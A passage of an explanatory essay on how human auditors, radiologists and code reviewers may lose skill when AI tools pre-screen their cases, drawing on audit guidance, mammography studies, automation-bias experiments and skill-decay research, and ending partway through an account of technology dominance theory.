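# Loss of skill among auditors and reviewers who rely on AI pre-screening, and what it does to human oversight

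## What AI pre-screening changes in a reviewer's job

In AI pre-screening, or triage, an AI tool sorts cases before any person sees them. It determines which cases reach a human reviewer, or in what order. It passes some on (the flagged items) and lets the rest through without review (the cleared items). The reviewers include auditors, inspectors, radiologists and airport screeners, who all search large amounts of mostly sound material for the few things that are wrong. Employers, and in some fields legislators, rely on reviewers to catch the tool's mistakes. It is unclear whether they can keep doing so, because someone who handles only flagged items gets little practice at searching unsorted ones, and an unused skill may fade. Researchers call this loss deskilling.

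### Where AI tools already sort the cases

A financial auditor gives an independent opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of serious misstatement. Auditors check the journals, the individual entries in a company's ledger, for fraud, since a manager can inflate profits with a false entry. They have long filtered journals by simple rules, such as value or time of posting, and followed up the ones selected. *AI in audit* (2025), a guide from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), describes how an invented firm might add AI to this filter. A model scores each journal by how unusual it is compared with the others, the firm combines that score with simple rules like the old ones, and the audit team must follow up every journal above a set threshold. In most cases in the example, the new tool selects about as many journals as the old method, or fewer. The example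 is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence of how well such tools work. But when the FRC (2025) announced the guide, its executive director of regulatory standards, Mark Babington, said that AI tools were becoming a reality in certain audit scenarios.

In *Auditors and AI in the New Era of Audit*, Barton (2025) says one attraction of AI tools is that they can analyse an entire dataset, where auditors used to draw a sample. Barton is a managing partner at Deloitte and has his firm's platform to promote, but the point seems fair. He does not discuss a side effect of this change. Auditors see plenty of ordinary entries in a random sample, but not when a tool scans everything and forwards only the entries that look odd.

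In breast screening, radiologists read X-ray images (mammograms) of women who have no symptoms. More than 99% of these examinations show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. In Germany, two radiologists read each examination independently. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women at 12 German sites, where 119 radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use a viewer with AI support. The software tagged 56.7% of all examinations as "normal" in the worklist. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, after statistical adjustment for their choice of when to use it. Concerns about lost skill have to be weighed against gains of that size.

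In code review, the software industry's nearest equivalent to an audit, a second developer reads each change for mistakes and security holes before it goes into a product. AI tools now write some of these changes, and another AI tool may have commented on the lines that look risky before the human reviewer sees them. There is less evidence on how reviewers cope here than in medicine. The Cyprus Mail's *AI adoption highlights need for human oversight skills* reports an analysis by Shilpi Handa of the market research firm IDC, who cites surveys from 2026 in which junior developers often lacked the architectural and security knowledge to judge AI-written code but trusted it anyway. The newspaper does not identify the surveys, so this is more an industry concern than a finding. Handa also describes AI security-testing tools that produce reports faster than people can verify them. At least one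 major platform that pays outsiders for finding flaws has paused programmes because of the surge, which also gives firms a reason to add another AI tool to screen material before it reaches the reviewer.

### What the reviewer still sees

Pre-screening tools differ in how much of the original material reviewers still see, and some remove cases from human review altogether. DERM, an AI system for suspected skin cancer, can work this way in the British health service, the NHS. *The technologies*, published by NICE, the institute that assesses treatments and devices for the NHS, describes how staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. If the software labels the lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent cancer pathway with written advice. A dermatologist sees only the lesions that DERM labels as cancer or pre-cancer.

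AI pre-screening is appealing because only 6% of urgent referrals prove to be skin cancer, according to NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* estimates that the AI tool DERM could discharge around 30% of cases from the pathway. NHS England advises sites to consider starting with a clinician's second read and moving to autonomous use once they have confidence in how the system runs locally. For patients with black or brown skin, it wants the second read to continue throughout the three-year evaluation. Once DERM runs autonomously, nobody at the site routinely looks at the cases it has called benign. This removes the step most likely to find a silent miss, which is a faulty case that a tool clears with no sign of a problem.

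Other designs remove cases at both ends of the risk range. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) has summarised one in which the AI handled low-risk and high-risk mammograms by itself and people read only those in between, which cut their workload by 49.7%. A radiologist in that position would not see the clearly healthy or clearly diseased cases.

A tool can also rank cases so that the reviewer starts with the most suspicious and works down. The reviewer can in principle reach every case, but the low-ranked ones get whatever attention is left over. If a deadline cuts the queue short, the remaining cases go unreviewed even though no one chose a threshold for excluding them. Scores can also be used to allocate attention deliberately. In one trial that Eisemann and colleagues cite, the score determined whether one radiologist or two read an examination.

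A tool that marks suspicious spots still leaves the whole case for the reviewer to examine. With the German software, the radiologist first read the images without any marks. An alert showing where to look appeared only if the radiologist called an examination unsuspicious and the software rated it highly suspicious. The alert appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women proved to have cancer. The "normal" tags, however, were visible in the worklist before the reading began. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination with that tag and 30 seconds on one with no classification. Some of the difference may reflect easier images. Still, a reviewer who sees every case can spend much less time on those a tool has already called normal.

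The radiologists did find 20 cancers among the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI group. If the software had removed those examinations, all 20 cancers would have been missed without anyone noticing. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read any of the tagged examinations, there would have been 56.7% less reading, 15% fewer women would have been recalled for further tests than without AI, and the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher. That is a strong argument for removal. But the calculation relies on decisions by radiologists who were still reading the full range of images, so it cannot show how they would perform after some years of seeing only the other 43%.

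Finally, the tool can draft a verdict for a person to approve. *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*, from the accountants' professional body ACCA, mentions two examples from the regulator's newer guidance: an AI tool that summarises board minutes, and one that reviews contracts to test whether a company has recorded its revenue properly. Here the auditor sees the tool's conclusion before reading the document, and may not read the document at all. Approving AI-written code is similar, except that the reviewer has to open the code to check anything. Real products mix these arrangements. DERM, for example, removes the benign cases and attaches a suspected diagnosis to the rest.

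### Catch rate, false alarm rate and a worked example

Two numbers describe how well a tool sorts cases. The catch rate is the share of faulty cases found by the tool, the reviewer or the two together, and one has to say which. The false alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the tool flags. (Medical papers call the catch rate sensitivity, and they report specificity, which is 100% minus the false alarm rate.) Lowering the threshold for flagging a case catches more faults but also flags more sound cases.

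*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports an evaluation of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 NHS mammograms. The AI had a catch rate of 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader, and a false alarm rate of 5.7%, against 4.8%. Both catch rates probably look low because the researchers followed the women for 39 months, long enough for cancers to surface that nobody had seen at screening. When they ran the system on live cases at 12 sites, the data had shifted and they needed to reset the threshold. A tool's catch rate therefore depends on the cases it screens and can change when those cases change.

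In a hypothetical audit, a company has 100,000 transactions, of which 1,000 are faulty. The AI tool flags 95% of the faulty transactions and 2% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Sound | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,930 | 97,070 | 100,000 |

The reviewers get 2,930 items instead of 100,000, and 32% of them are faulty, compared with 1% in an unsorted pile. The 97,070 cleared items include 50 faulty ones that the tool missed, about one in 1,940. However good the reviewers are, they cannot find those 50 by working through the flagged items, so the tool and reviewers together can catch at most 95% of the faults. If the reviewers recognise 90% of the faulty items that reach them, the joint catch rate is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, and 145 faults get through.

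The results depend heavily on how common faults are. If 6% of cases were faulty, the proportion among urgent skin referrals, three quarters of the items the same tool flagged would be faulty, and one in every 308 items it cleared would have an undetected fault.

### How the tool can fail

The simplest failure is an outage, when the tool stops and everybody knows it. The reviewers then have all 100,000 transactions, unsorted. They can wait for a repair or search the transactions themselves, and how well they search depends on how much of the skill they have kept.

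Some outages are only partial. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) notes that a fault in an ordinary component around an AI model, such as a data connector, document loader or cloud platform, may stop the system from running or leave it working on incomplete information. For example, a tool that never received the December ledger can still return a tidy list of flagged items from the other eleven months.

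Silent misses can also come from the tool's method. The journal tool in the FRC's invented audit looks for entries that are unusual relative to the rest, so an entry that the company consistently posts to the wrong kind of account looks normal and may pass. The firm therefore runs a rule-based check alongside the model. In the same example, the tool flags a group of journals because their values are uncommon for entries with that description at that time, but the team finds that the values are correct. This suggests that the problem lies in the other journals with the same description, which the tool has cleared. The team checks them and finds genuine transactions under wrong descriptions. The tool's output did not point to those journals. The team checked them because they questioned the reason for the flag and knew enough about journals to see that it didn't make sense.

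Unlike a silent miss, a wrong verdict or explanation is in front of the reviewer. The FRC groups the defects of language models into fabricated information, omissions, distortions of meaning, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. To catch any of these, the reviewer must go back to the underlying document and be willing to overrule a fluent text. Omissions are harder to notice because nothing in a summary shows what is missing. Even a correct output can mislead. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool checks contracts for leases and summarises the parts it finds. The auditor mistakes this for a summary of the whole contracts and never looks for other obligations.

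### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

The FRC mentions that human expertise may erode over time but doesn't pursue the point, because its guidance covers only the quality of individual audits. The problem is much older than AI auditing. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is one of the best-known descriptions of it. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about operators in industrial control rooms.

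She started from an inconsistency in how designers think. They regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can, but they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator's remaining duties are usually to monitor the automatic system and to take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated process requires skills the operator has stopped using. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may in effect be a beginner again. When the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the task requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge argued that knowledge also depends on use, because people easily recall what they use often and build a working understanding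 of a process only by acting on it and seeing what happens. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Bainbridge argued that monitoring is also a problem. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Designers also installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. She concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously", but a pre-screening tool that silently misses a problem does not.

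Her paper draws on other people's studies of process control, and only part of its argument applies to auditing. Auditors rarely need to act within seconds or with precise manual timing. Her points about knowledge apply more directly, because auditors, too, learn what a normal ledger looks like by working through ledgers. But her operator had almost nothing to do between failures, whereas the reviewers in the worked example judge 2,930 items. They still practise judgement on the flagged items but no longer practise searching through everything else.

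Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or training them on simulators if that isn't possible. She added that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has foreseen, so the training has to teach general strategies. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training their operators.

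## Deskilling told apart from inattention, over-trust and skills never learned

Bainbridge's control-room operators had rusty skills and also found it hard to keep watching a plant where almost nothing happened. Either problem can lead to a missed fault, and the missed fault alone isn't enough to tell which one caused it. An auditor who passes a false journal entry may have forgotten how to recognise one, which is deskilling. But she may instead have trusted the tool, stopped looking carefully after hundreds of sound entries, or never learned what a false entry looks like.

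### What counts as deskilling

Deskilling is a fall in unaided skill that a person once had, caused by relying on a tool. Unaided skill means the person's catch rate on unsorted cases with the tool switched off and enough time to review them, so that rushed work isn't mistaken for lost skill. Skill can also fade through illness or a long absence, and a catch rate can fall because the cases have become harder. To blame the tool, an employer would therefore need to compare people who used it with colleagues who did the same work without it over the same period.

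Newcomers who never acquired a skill cannot lose it, so their problem is different from deskilling. Natali, Marconi and colleagues call it "upskilling inhibition" in *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, and a plainer name is never-learned skill. An example is a trainee who could have reached a catch rate of 90% but stays at 70% because the tool does the work she would have learned from. Her score is lower than it could have been, but it has never fallen.

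Deskilling also has an older meaning, which Harry Braverman used in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974): managers break skilled work into standard tasks that lower-paid, less skilled people can perform. Natali and colleagues treat this as consistent with the loss of skill in a person, but either can occur without the other. If an audit firm moves its senior staff elsewhere and hires juniors to approve flagged items, it has deskilled the job in Braverman's sense, though the seniors may be as skilled as before. Conversely, an auditor can keep her title, salary and formal authority while her ability to search a ledger declines.

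People who still have the skill to find a fault can miss it for three other reasons. Automation complacency means checking a tool less closely because it is usually right. Automation bias means following the tool's wrong advice, or overlooking a problem because the tool did not report it. The prevalence effect means that people miss a larger share of the targets they are searching for when those targets are rare.

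These problems can feed into one another. Some of the medical papers that Natali and colleagues reviewed describe over-reliance on AI as a cause of deskilling, and others describe it as a result. Both could be true, because someone who checks less gets less practice, and someone who can no longer judge a case alone has little choice but to follow the tool.

### Four measurements of one reviewer

An employer could tell these explanations apart by measuring one reviewer's catch rate under four conditions. With the tool on, she judges some faulty cases that it has labelled correctly and others that it has wrongly labelled sound. With the tool off, she reviews one set in which faults are as rare as in her real work, and another in which perhaps half the cases are faulty and she has ample time. Faults are also common in the tool-on sets, so their rarity can't explain misses there. Each row of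 the table shows the pattern to expect if only that explanation applied.

| Explanation | Tool on and right | Tool on and wrong | Tool off, faults rare | Tool off, many faults, ample time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation complacency | High | Low | High | High |
| Automation bias | High | Low | High | High |
| Prevalence effect | High | High | Low | High |
| Deskilling | High | Low | Low | Low, but high in the past |
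| Never-learned skill | High | Low | Low | Low, and never high |

In the column for many faults and ample time, only deskilling and never-learned skill lower the score, and an earlier score on a comparable set shows which of the two is responsible. Complacency and bias produce the same catch rates, so telling them apart requires a record of what the reviewer did. Never opening the invoice behind the tool's wrong verdict points to complacency, while reading it with her usual care and still agreeing with the tool is bias.

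Suppose an auditor found 90% of the faults in the fault-rich set before her firm bought the tool. She now finds 95% when the tool is right, 50% when it is wrong, 65% when it is off and faults are rare, and 88% when it is off and faults are common. She defers to the tool and misses rare faults, but her skill is intact. A colleague who also used to find 90% now scores 95%, 45%, 45% and 60% in the same four conditions, so he has lost skill. A trainee with the same scores as him who found only 55% when she joined never had the skill. If the set contains 50 faults, the first auditor's drop from 90% to 88% is one fault and could easily be chance, while her colleague's drop to 60% is 15 faults.

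If the tool normally hides the cases it clears, the employer must show them to reviewers during the test, with the tool's verdict attached. Otherwise no reviewer could catch a fault that the tool had cleared. The fault-rich set needs ordinary sound cases and the kinds of fault the tool tends to clear. A set of only typical flagged items would measure judgement on those items but not the ability to search for faults. The employer must also count false alarms, since a reviewer can reach a perfect catch rate by calling everything faulty. The rare-fault condition takes a lot of reviewer time, because at a fault rate of 1% a reviewer has to read 2,000 cases to meet 20 faults.

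Scores from before AI use are also scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) treats automation bias and loss of unaided skill as separate harms of medical AI. Of the nine main studies it appraises, only one, on colonoscopy, compared unaided performance before and after routine use of AI. Each of the experiments on the rival explanations covers only part of the four-condition test.

### Rare faults

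Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had 12 people look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of other objects. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did and each person searched 2,000 images. The task was the same throughout, so a lack of skill can't explain the difference. People who rarely find anything tend to give up sooner on each image and want more evidence before they report a target.

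Radiologists show a similar pattern with real cancers. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread the cases over nine months to keep cancers at about 1% of the cases the radiologists read. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Nine months after that phase ended, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

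That is close to running both tool-off conditions on the same group. The match is imperfect because the images carried overlays from an older kind of detection software, the radiologists knew in the laboratory that they were in a study, and each inserted case had only one reader in the clinic. The radiologists also raised more false alarms in the laboratory (27% against 20%), although that difference could be due to chance. When faults are common, reviewers may therefore catch more of them partly because they are readier to report one, which is another reason to count false alarms in any test of skill.

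When the tool in the worked example stops, the proportion of faulty items in front of the reviewers drops from 32% to 1%. Because of the prevalence effect, they would probably miss a larger share of the faults even if they had lost no skill. A firm that compared its reviewers' catch rate on flagged items with their catch rate during an outage could mistake this effect for deskilling.

How much the rate changes depends on how much the tool clears. In breast screening, removing half of the examinations would raise the share with cancer only from about 0.4% to 0.8%, according to Wolfe, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). The size of the effect in audit work is also uncertain, because Wolfe's searchers scanned pictures, whereas an auditor reading a contract follows a procedure and can go back over it. The chance to go back may matter a good deal. According to *Rare targets are rarely missed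 in correctable search* (2007), searchers speed up when targets are rare, and many of their misses are hasty responses they can correct if the task lets them.

### Wrong advice from the tool

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that compares the two conditions in which the tool is on. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and were shown a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

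| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The figures don't show how the same people would have rated those images with no suggestion, so some of the gap might come from harder images.

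In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided. Six weeks later the readers went through the same cases with a commercial AI product that marked suspicious regions. The software missed 14 cancers in the set. The readers' median detection rate for those cancers was 71% without the software and 39% with it. Lost skill is a poor explanation for the drop, because the readers had found many of these cancers unaided six weeks earlier.

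Cameras also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the software missed, readers fixed their gaze on points in the image 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without the software. That drop is small, while their catch rate fell by almost half. This suggests that they looked at the images nearly as actively as before but judged them differently, which would be bias more than complacency, though gaze counts are a crude measure of attention.

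The readers didn't simply follow the software, either. Among healthy women whom the software had wrongly marked, they correctly cleared 39% with its help and only 21% without it. They seem to have been better at dismissing a wrong mark than at noticing when the software had silently missed a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press report on the version published in the journal *Radiology* in July 2026, describes the work as a pilot. Two thirds of the cases were cancers, a far higher share than in real screening, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a clinic.

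Both experiments used far more wrong advice than a decent product gives, and following a good tool's advice usually helps. RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* describes a Dutch-led study in which 12 radiologists read examinations from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI support, the radiologists detected cancer more accurately and spent more time on the regions that contained real lesions.

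Reviewers can also trust a tool too little. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists read scans after an AI first reader and missed cancers in 45 of 1,760 readings. In 13 of those 45, the AI had flagged the cancer and the radiologist dismissed it. A reviewer who often dismisses correct flags will score badly even with the tool on. Her score with the tool off helps show whether she distrusts the tool or cannot recognise the fault.

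The nearest parallel for auditors is a tool that drafts a verdict before they have read the document. None of these experiments tested that, and reviewers have more chances to check a claim step by step in a contract than in a mammogram.

### A better tool and less effort

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Dell'Acqua, examines how hard people work when a tool is good. His mathematical model begins with a person who can either accept the AI's verdict without further work or spend time and effort, valued at C, to find the right answer for certain. If a correct decision is worth 1, checking is worth 1 − C, and accepting the verdict is worth the probability that it is right. A sensible person therefore checks only when that probability is below 1 − C.

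With C at 0.1, she checks every verdict that is less than 90% certain and accepts the rest. If she accepts a hundred verdicts that are each 92% certain, about eight will be wrong. As the AI improves, more of its verdicts pass the 90% mark, so she checks fewer. Joint accuracy can therefore fall as the tool gets better, until the tool is so good that its remaining errors hardly matter. This is complacency without any loss of skill, since the model assumes that she always finds the right answer when she checks.

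To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, deciding from a CV whether the candidate was good enough at maths to interview. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each candidate's measured ability. He randomly assigned each recruiter to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and he told them how accurate theirs was. They judged four applications alone and eight with their AI and feedback on each answer. The main results come from the last 32, which they judged without feedback.

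Recruiters with AI of any quality did better on average than those without. Those with the 75% tool spent longer on each application than those with the 85% tool and were slightly more accurate. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence, but not on the simple choice of whether to interview.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters chose correctly 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse tool and 74.4% with the better one. He points out that the descriptions the two groups read of their tools differed in wording as well as in the percentages given, and he doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. He is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort, which are the ones relevant to complacency.

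Collins also notes that the recruiters with the better tool would have reached 85% if they had accepted everything it recommended. Their own judgement made the results worse. A human check improves the results only if the person checking can tell which verdicts are wrong, which takes skill as well as effort.

This experiment can't show deskilling, because the recruiters worked unaided only on the first four applications, before they were given any AI. Readers have nevertheless taken it as evidence of deskilling. Collins quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which describes the recruiters with high-quality AI as having become less skilled in their own judgement. The task resembles audit work more than mammography does, since it consists of reading documents and reaching a verdict. But the whole job took about an hour and the tool was unfamiliar, so we can learn little from it about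 someone who has used one for years.

### Hard cases

A reviewer may work slowly and miss faults when the tool goes down, but return to her old catch rate within an hour. She has not lost the skill as defined above, because the definition allows adequate time, and an auditor can usually spare an hour. This holds only if nobody helped her, since a colleague who corrected her first mistakes may have retaught her something she had lost. A tester should therefore withhold the answers until the end of the session and record the score for each part separately.

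Another reviewer can recite every rule on expenses but no longer notices when a claim breaks one. The skill in question is finding breaches, not knowing the rules. If she finds them when they are common and she has plenty of time, she probably missed the earlier ones because of rarity or inattention. If she still misses the kind of breach she used to find, she has lost the ability to recognise it, even though she remembers the rule.

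The test set needs several examples of each kind of breach, because one kind can be very rare even where faults in general are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players have less at stake than auditors, but a reviewer who handles a hundred ordinary breaches a year and one forged signature could well have the same difficulty spotting the forgery.

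The last case is a team whose only remaining expert leaves. The team's catch rate with the tool off drops sharply at once, although no one's personal skill has changed. Whether the people who stayed have deskilled depends on their history. If they once had the skill and let it fade while the expert covered for them, they have deskilled, and the expert's departure exposed it. If they joined after the tool arrived and never learned to work without it, the firm has a training problem that began years earlier. If the firm stopped hiring experts because the tool seemed to make them unnecessary, Braverman's sense of deskilling fits best. A single score for the whole team can't distinguish these histories, so the employer needs scores for each person.

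### Why the remedy depends on the cause

Employers who suspect inattention can shorten sessions, add breaks or rotate staff between tasks, but these measures don't restore a lost skill. An attentive auditor who can no longer recognise a forged invoice will still approve it. A more accurate tool doesn't restore the skill either, and under Dell'Acqua's model it may lead her to check even less.

Training does not fully prevent missed targets or over-trust. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that newly trained screeners miss rare targets too. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from an AI model still misled physicians trained in how such systems work, though the training may have helped them somewhat.

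Even measures designed to help people find rare targets often fail. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and his co-workers tried in the laboratory, including having people search in pairs and making them respond more slowly. The only change that improved detection of rare targets was adding short bursts of trials in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms, and in an audit someone has to spend time investigating each sound transaction flagged by mistake.

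Auditors who have lost a skill and those who never learned it both need practice without the tool, but in different amounts. An auditor who once found 90% of faults may need only a refresher. A newcomer who has never found more than 55% needs the training that her older colleagues got from doing the work by hand.

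## How pre-screening removes the practice that keeps reviewers skilled

Auditors who learned the job by hand practised several abilities at once, mostly without thinking about it. With pre-screening, they still use some of these abilities every day but rarely use others, so any loss of skill is likely to be uneven.

### Four parts of a reviewer's skill

Jarijch (2025), in *Impact of Process Mining Tools on Process Analysis*, notes that the literature contains no full list of auditors' tasks, although researchers treat pattern recognition as one of the main measures of auditors' expertise. Jarijch plans to compile that list and then measure auditors' skills before and after one of the four largest accounting firms introduces an automation tool. Until such a list exists, a rough division of the work into four parts is enough.

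Searching means going through unsorted material and deciding where to look, how long to look and when to move on. Knowing how sound cases vary lets an auditor pass a strange-looking year-end adjustment because she has seen hundreds like it that were fine. Knowing the rules includes knowing when a company may count a sale as revenue. Diagnosing means working out why something is wrong, and therefore where else the same cause may have produced errors. The team in the FRC's invented audit was diagnosing when it asked why the tool had flagged correct journals.

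The table shows how much practice a reviewer still gets in each part under the four kinds of pre-screening.

| What the tool does | Searching | How sound cases vary | Rules | Diagnosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the cases it clears | Only within a flagged case | Only odd-looking sound cases | Yes | Yes |
| Ranks cases by suspicion | Less, since the likely faults come first | Only as far down the list as she gets | Yes | Yes |
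| Marks suspicious spots | Yes, if she reads the case before the marks appear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drafts a verdict | Only if she opens the document | Only if she opens the document | Yes | Little, if the draft gives the reason |

Removing cases takes away the most practice in the first two parts, but the amount lost depends on the size of each case. A radiologist who receives a flagged mammogram still has a whole image to search, while an auditor who receives a flagged one-line journal entry has nothing left to look for. When a tool drafts verdicts instead, the reviewer can still read every document, but she can approve a draft using little more than her knowledge of the rules, and on a busy day she probably will.

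### A year's practice for ten reviewers

Suppose ten reviewers share the hypothetical company's 100,000 transactions equally. Before the firm buys the tool, each reads 10,000 a year. Afterwards they divide the 2,930 flagged items, which is 293 each.

| One reviewer's year | Before the tool | With the tool | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transactions read | 10,000 | 293 | 2.9% |
| Sound transactions | 9,900 | 198 | 2% |
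| Faulty transactions | 100 | 95 | 95% |

Reviewers lose practice at finding faults because the tool has already located them. They still handle nearly every known kind of fault, apply the rules and diagnose causes.

The reviewer still reads 198 sound transactions, all of which the tool flagged as suspicious. They give her plenty of useful practice in telling real faults from false alarms, but noticing a fault in an entry that looks ordinary takes a different skill.

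The five faults that no longer reach her matter more than their number suggests, because a tool usually misses things for a reason. Suppose the 100 faults come in 20 kinds, with five examples of each. If the tool missed faults at random, she would still see nearly every kind in most years. But if it overlooks entries that the company always posts to the wrong account, all five misses may be of that kind, and she goes from seeing five examples a year to none. The firm would need her for those faults, since the tool finds the others.

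Few auditors ever read every transaction. Where samples and filters already left most of the ledger unread, an AI tool takes away less practice than the table suggests. Auditors could also spend the time saved on other work that uses the same skills. In *AI Use in Auditing*, an interview study by Seethamraju and Hecimovic (2025), one audit manager expected AI to take over tedious tasks and free auditors to make judgements elsewhere.

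On the other hand, the firm may decide it no longer needs ten reviewers. One person who used to read 10,000 transactions a year could perhaps handle all 2,930 flagged items, even if each takes three times as long. That person would see 950 faults a year, far more than before, but would still get no practice searching a ledger.

### How fast unused skills fade

Psychologists have measured skill loss mostly by training people, leaving them without practice and testing them again. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) pooled 178 such results after dropping 11 outliers. They expressed each loss in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If trained reviewers averaged a catch rate of 90% with a standard deviation of five points, a loss of one standard deviation would lower the average to 85%.

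| Time without practice | Average loss, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Less than a day | None |
| 1 to 7 days | 1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 1.27 |

The abstract gives the loss after a year as 1.4, but the detailed results give 1.27, based on only three data points. Half of the data cover gaps of a week or less. The losses don't grow steadily with time, probably because the figures for each interval come from different studies with different tasks. The table therefore doesn't show how one person's skill declines over time.

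Arthur and colleagues found clearer differences between kinds of task. Performance fell by an average of 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, and by 0.75 on physical tasks. The loss was 1.00 where researchers had scored accuracy and 0.32 where they had scored speed. Reviewers may therefore be prone to larger losses, because they do cognitive work in which accuracy counts most. These results don't show which of the four parts fades first. The reviewers in the example still practise the rules and diagnosis, so searching and the feel for sound cases are more at risk. Both depend heavily on perceptual skills, which Arthur and colleagues did not focus on. They suggested further research into whether those skills fade at a different rate.

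Later reviews disagree about the size of the loss. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which drew on 111 results from training relevant to organisations, reports an average loss of only 0.38 and no clear linear link between the loss and the time without practice. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger review with 1,344 results from 457 reports, shows losses that grow with each month. People had lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. If those figures held for auditing, a reviewer whose training had raised her catch rate from 50% to 90% would be down to 70% in little more than half a year.

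These findings probably don't apply directly to auditing, because the 2025 review covers skills with a physical component, such as operating equipment. Two other differences suggest that experienced reviewers would lose less skill. Arthur and colleagues excluded anyone who had practised during the gap, but a reviewer with a pre-screening tool still uses part of her skill. And 88% of their data came from laboratory studies, where people typically learned a task and then stopped, while an auditor with ten years of manual work has practised far beyond basic competence. Arthur and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which such extra practice slowed forgetting, although their own data varied too little to test the idea well.

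The decay studies show that people lose trained skills when they stop using them, often within months and sometimes within weeks, but they can't be used to predict when a particular auditor will lose hers. *Procedural skill retention and decay* also warns researchers to separate what people have retained from what they quickly relearn during the test. The same problem arises with a reviewer who works badly for an hour after the AI goes down and then recovers.

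### The theory of technology dominance

In 1998, the accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance, which describes what happens to professionals who rely on such tools. Large accounting firms had hoped in the 1980s to cut labour costs with expert systems, programs that apply the rules of human experts. Arnold and Sutton wanted to explain why the firms had since all but abandoned them.

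Twenty-five years later Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2023), in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, tried to explain how and why the predicted effects come about. In a 2022 draft of that paper, Sutton and colleagues set out the eight propositions of the original theory beside their additions. The original has three stages:

- **Reliance.** People with little experience rely on a tool more than people with a moderate amount. Experienced people rely on it when the task is complex, when they know the tool well and when it works through a problem in much the way they do.
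- **Short-term effects.** A tool improves the decisions of someone whose expertise matches its own. Where the two don't match, the risk of a poor decision is higher the less expert the user is.
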